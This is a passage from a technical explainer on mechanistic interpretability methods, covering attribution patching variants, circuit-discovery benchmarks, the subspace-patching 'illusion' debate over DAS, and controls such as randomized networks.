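3. For every component outside the top of the AtP* ranking (the top 1,024 in their demonstration), test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least some threshold θ.
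4. Find the lowest θ at which the test rejects that hypothesis for all of them. With the chosen confidence, such as 99%, no missed component has a larger effect.

The test assumes that the effect of patching several components together is roughly the sum of their individual effects, and that the results are roughly normally distributed. Strong interactions such as AND gates would violate the first assumption.

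### The tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran separate searches over MLP neurons and over parts of attention heads (queries, keys, values and outputs), counting each neuron or part separately at every token position. All the main tests used noising and measured its effect on the log probability of the correct next token.

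Three tests each used a single pair of prompts. One pair asked which country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Another was a pair of IOI sentences, and the third consisted of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Two more tests averaged over many pairs. One used 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the other used 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

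The competing methods all used real patches. "Iterative" patches components one by one in an uninformed order. "Subsampling" ranks them by the random-set comparison described above. "Blocks" patches fixed groups and then examines the members of the most influential ones, and "Hierarchical" does the same with nested groups. Each method's compute was measured as the total number of forward passes needed to make its estimates and then verify components in ranked order until all K components with the largest true effects had been found.

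Attribution patching beat all of these alternatives, and AtP* found important components that plain AtP had ranked too low. Its lead shrank only somewhat on the unrelated passages, so the method doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop's extra passes made AtP* look worse on a summary score that gives heavy weight to the first few components found. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often does not occur on the next. Their recommendations follow from this:

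| What the researcher is searching | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Heads or neurons, on one pair of prompts | AtP* |
| Parts of attention heads, on many pairs | AtP with the softmax correction |
| Neurons, on many pairs | Plain AtP |
| Whole layers or windows of layers | Ordinary patching, or Blocks (one pair) or Subsampling (many pairs) if that costs too much |

In these tests a "true" effect means the effect of an ordinary patch, so AtP* shares that method's weaknesses, such as underestimating an effect that backup behaviour partly hides. The researchers compared rankings but did not check how accurate the estimated sizes were, or compare their results with circuits that people had worked out by hand. On the IOI pairs, AtP* was also notably worse at predicting the effects of denoising than of noising. This result is unexplained and limits the recommendations.

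### From components to connections

A model has far more connections than components. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests connections one at a time with real patches, and each test requires a forward pass. For the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those tests with a linear estimate, in what they call edge attribution patching (EAP). Nanda's post had already sketched the formula. For a connection from component u to component v, it is:

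score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Researchers can compute both factors for the whole model with two forward passes and one backward pass, and then remove the connections with the lowest scores. Syed and colleagues report that this outperformed all existing methods of automated circuit discovery, including ACDC.

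Kramár and colleagues calculate that multiplying the factors for every pair already takes more compute in Pythia-2.8B than obtaining the factors. When scoring connections, they would keep the softmax correction but leave out GradDrop, because opposing routes out of a component now have separate scores and no longer cancel.

Saturation remains a problem, which the most widely used successor, EAP-IG, addresses with integrated gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that where the metric is locally flat at the clean input, the gradient there understates the effect of a connection. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In the invented attention example, averaging the slope at scores of 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6 gives an estimated change of −0.498, which is almost exactly right, while the single slope gave −0.015. Each added point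 requires extra passes.

### How the methods compare now

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the broadest comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), from IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each method, they extracted circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They noised everything outside each circuit and computed the circuit's faithfulness, f, the share of the model's logit difference it recovered. The main score is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1 across all sizes. Lower is better, and 0 means that even the smallest circuits match the model. The table gives some of the results.

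| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
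| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with averaging over inputs first overall, but its lead on this score is small. Its average over all eleven combinations of task and model is 0.07, against 0.08 for plain EAP, and without the result for IOI in Qwen, plain EAP would be slightly ahead. Whole components score poorly partly because including one brings in all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

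Real patching, which the AtP* tests treated as ground truth, did not always find the best circuits. In a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because patching was so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, a deeper problem that attribution methods share.

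In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the accuracy of individual estimates by comparing attribution patching with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2 small, the estimate for head 4.11, part of the IOI circuit, was 4.4 times too small, which lowered the head's rank from 7th to 27th.

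They trace most of the error to curvature, the bending of the metric that a straight line misses:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The curvature came mainly from the rest of the network. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang count AtP* as a local repair and conclude that such repairs are incomplete. But they didn't test AtP*, they measured neurons rather than the attention softmax, and GradDrop, which is part of AtP*, is not a local repair.

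Adding the missing term in five small steps cut the error on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B from 20% to 4%, but on factual recall in Gemma-2 9B it cut the error only from 61% to 57%. It also takes a lot of compute. By the paper's own count, even the one-step version needs two backward passes per head and prompt, while an ordinary patch needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Real patching is therefore the better check for a short list of doubtful heads. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes it as common practice to rank connections by attribution and confirm the top ones with patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the errors found by patching some components to adjust the estimates for the others. It can do this because a few components account for most of the error, and each one's error is similar across prompts of the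 same task.

A method can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes how EAP computes gradients, and evaluated it by the faithfulness of whole circuits. When Zhang and Wang scored GIM on individual heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

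Better estimates alone would not make circuits stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and found that they varied greatly between prompts. EAP added more noise. The researchers also resampled the data 100 times, reran the search on each sample and measured how many connections the resulting circuits shared. In other tests, they paraphrased prompts and changed settings such as how scores are averaged. Nearly all of these changes produced markedly different circuits, in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. The researchers recommend that every study resample its data and report how much the circuit changes.

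The score used to choose between circuits can also favour the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Some of this must come from the measures, since the score compares whole output distributions (by KL divergence) while the check counts only matching answers. The researchers also found a cause in the patching. Noising everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well on those unusual inputs. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favouring the better circuit in 96.

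## Checking whether a successful patch shows what the model does

A patch can put a model into a state that no ordinary input produces, so the output may change for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of an activation.

### Patching a single direction

A component may carry several pieces of information at once, each along its own direction in the activation vector or in a subspace spanned by a few directions. Subspace patching replaces only that part of the activation. For one direction, written as a vector v of length 1, the formula is:

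patched = base + (p_source − p_base) × v

Here "base" is the activation in the run that receives the patch. The numbers p_source and p_base are the dot products of v with the source and base activations, and they measure how far each extends along v. The patch does not change the part of the base activation at right angles to v.

There are infinitely many directions to try, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a subspace to patch. The researcher specifies how the output should change if the patch transfers a certain piece of information, and DAS adjusts the subspace until patching it has that effect. The training signal comes only from the output, so the resulting subspace may not be one that the model itself uses.

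Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how the search for a direction to patch can go wrong. A patch works only if the activation along the direction differs between the two prompts and can affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by being the sum of two unrelated parts that each meet only one. The disconnected part varies with the input but does not affect later components. The dormant part could change the output but has nearly the same value on every ordinary prompt. Patching either part alone does almost nothing. Patching along their sum takes the difference in the disconnected part and adds some of it to the dormant part.

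They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden values:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The value h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x′ = 5 into a run with x = 1, along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

- base and source activations: (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5)
- difference along v: 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2
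- amount added: (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0)
- patched activation: (3, 2, 1)
- output: 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is the same as if h₃ had been patched, but h₃ still has its old value of 1. The change came through h₂, which is 0 for every real input.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI circuit, where a position signal from the S-Inhibition heads steers the Name Movers away from one of the two name positions. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but a position signal copied from one prompt into the other directs the Name Movers to the wrong name. A successful patch therefore lowers the logit difference. A drop of 100% means that the model gives both names the same logit, and a larger drop means that it gives the wrong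 name a higher one.

They trained DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. These sites lie between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

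| What was patched | MLP layer 8: drop in logit difference (answers flipped) | Residual stream: drop in logit difference (answers flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space cannot affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The residual-stream direction had roughly the same effect in all three tests. However, every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for that test "disconnected" meant only that a direction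 does not affect the three Name Movers' queries.

Another possible explanation for the MLP results is that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out. Patching one of them would then reveal a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, mainly because of an experiment in which they gave a copy of the MLP layer random weights, trained DAS on its hidden activations, and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the original direction had. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on where the layer is in the model.

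The researchers expect the same result in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Such a layer receives the signal from the residual stream, so some direction in its hidden space will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction can reproduce the signal there. DAS can get the result by combining these two hidden directions. Using a larger subspace doesn't avoid the problem. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the MLP patch lowered the logit difference by 62%, and the researchers judged it illusory too.

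These experiments suggest a procedure for checking a direction found by DAS:

1. Train it on many pairs of prompts and test it on pairs with new words and new templates.
2. Patch the whole component. If the direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, either the direction is illusory or something in the component normally cancels it.
3. Split the direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patch along the connected part alone. A large loss of effect is a warning sign.
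4. Measure how strongly the two kinds of prompt differ along each part. In the MLP layer, they differed much more along the disconnected part.
5. Search the residual stream at the same point. Every earlier contribution to that token position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.
6. Identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values to the residual-stream direction when the names changed order.
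7. Repeat the search with random weights in the component.

### Factual recall and model editing

Makelov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained a direction in one MLP layer, at the last token of the subject, to change the first answer to the second. These patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP layer barely changed the logit difference.

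This bears on a puzzle about editing models. Meng and colleagues had followed their causal tracing with ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by altering the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b determines which activations trigger the edit, and a determines what the edit adds to the layer's output. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits also work in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies.

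Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along one direction in an MLP layer, there is an edit of this form that changes the layer's output at the patched token by the same amount. The converse holds only approximately. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits with a somewhat more general intervention on one direction, but without its disconnected part, that intervention almost never produced the new fact. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route through a layer that never stored the fact. This doesn't make ROME a worse editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit in a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

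### The reply from the developers of DAS

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They considered the effect an ordinary property of distributed representations. Inputs can make activations vary in any direction, including directions that later components ignore, so even a valid direction can have a disconnected part.

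Their main example is the toy network, whose output depends only on movement along (0, 2, 1). Any direction at right angles to that one is disconnected. The direction (0, 0, 1), which isolates h₃ and which both sides regard as faithful, is the sum of a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). The full patch raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the connected part alone raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. By the test in step 3, the faithful direction would therefore count as illusory.

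The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the length of the vector. A footnote in the reply says that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales both parts to length 1 and that this would make the loss even larger. In fact it removes the loss. The effect of a patch grows with the square of the vector's length, and the squared length of the connected part is 0.2, so rescaling multiplies the effect by five. Doing the same calculations for the illusory direction gives:

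| Direction | Output, full patch | Output, connected part at original length | Output, connected part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| Illusory: (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | 5 | 2.6 (40%) | 5 (100%) |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, the faithful one by a wider margin, and both pass with rescaling. The toy network has only one output, so it has only one connected direction, and rescaling makes both connected parts the same vector. The toy network therefore can't show how well the test works in GPT-2 small, where the connected part of an MLP direction can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

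The calculation shows that researchers need to state whether they rescale the connected part to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace spanned by the connected part, which implies a vector of length 1. The connected part of their MLP direction had a length of about 0.75, so patching along it at its original length would have changed the layer's output only 56% as much. If the code rescales it, as described in the footnote, then rescaling increased the patch's effect, and shortening cannot explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%. The whole-layer result of −8% does not involve splitting the direction. The toy network has no comparable result, since patching its whole hidden layer changes the output to 5.

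Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, which is that the choice of faithful direction depends on treating h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the toy network's real parts. If the hidden layer is described with rotated axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the input, and the other two axes become a disconnected and a dormant direction. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think this would give worse explanations, because attention heads and MLP layers have been found to do different jobs. Wu and colleagues are more willing to accept that one computation can have several valid descriptions.

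The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and found that the learned direction flipped 70% of answers when patched in the residual stream and 4% when patched in the MLP layer, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They interpret 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", because the model solves about 91% of these prompts. They add that a percentage drop in logit difference can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50% but the behaviour is the same.

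That example starts from near indifference, but in the IOI test the average logit difference was about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would leave the right name about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large drop for one component, because several heads carry the position signal and few of them could flip an answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument. When they trained a direction in each layer 8 head separately, each head flipped 0% of answers, including 8.6 and 8.10, two of the known S-Inhibition heads. A low flip rate for a single component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

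The two sides agree that the MLP layer carries little or no usable information about name position. A researcher would have discarded the learned direction if they judged it by flipped answers, but might have kept it if they judged it by logit difference.

The reply is more persuasive on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, which many directions can probably do. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, and they doubt that these directions would work for other facts. The experiment is therefore little evidence about how DAS performs when researchers use it properly. It still shows that changing an answer by patching a layer does not establish that the layer stores the fact.

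The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR with Geiger, the second author of the reply, as a co-author. It keeps the word "illusion" in its title, the IOI results and the advice to search in the residual stream. The introduction now says that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, which is close to the reply's objection about factual recall. The toy network moves to an appendix, with one sign reversed, and the main text no longer includes the long defence of the word "illusion". These cuts may not be concessions, because the conference paper is much shorter and refers readers to the 2023 text as the full version. One caption reverses the scale by saying that 100% means no change, but the body defines the measure correctly.

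### Interactions with the rest of the model

Patching a whole component avoids the problem of mixed directions, but its result still depends on the state of everything else. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out this dependence. For any component, noising and denoising together provide four values of the metric: the clean run, the corrupted run, and each of them with the component patched. From these they calculate:

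denoising effect = corrupted run with clean component − corrupted run

noising effect = clean run − clean run with corrupted component

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's AND gate, it is +1 for either input, because noising detects the input and denoising doesn't. In the OR gate, the reverse is true and the interaction is −1. Real components fall in between. Head 9.9, the strongest Name Mover in GPT-2 small, had a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of only 0.294, so its interaction was −2.281. It ranked first among all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

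Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss heads that noising finds. The corrupted prompts in this experiment contained three unrelated names, so the output of heads that detect or pass on repetition had nothing downstream to interact with. All nine of the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", but it too describes a component in one setting, the corrupted run. They recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it.

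The size of the interaction depends heavily on the prompts. When the corruption only swapped the names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from the two patching directions had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly to the change, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. The ranking is therefore least reliable when a study patches in only one direction and uses very different prompts.

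Components also interact in groups, which single-head scores don't show. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced. The experiments also cast doubt on some of the circuit's labels. Three of the four Backup Name Movers that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working, so they do not behave like backups.

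### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that interpretability research needs similar controls, and proposes running each method on randomized networks as well as the trained one:

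p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. The researchers did not test patching, but the same control suits DAS if the whole search is repeated on each random network. Makelov and colleagues used a random MLP layer as a control of this kind, and the direction in the real layer did no better than the one in the random layer.

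A comparison with random networks does not help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. The paper's example is an OR gate whose two inputs, A and B, both copy a value X that is 0 or 1. A circuit with only A and one with only B both reproduce the output perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them because they are the same size. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 when the real network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. It is obvious which values to change in a network this small, but in a language model, where the alternative routes may operate only on some prompts, researchers do not know in advance which patches would distinguish the explanations.
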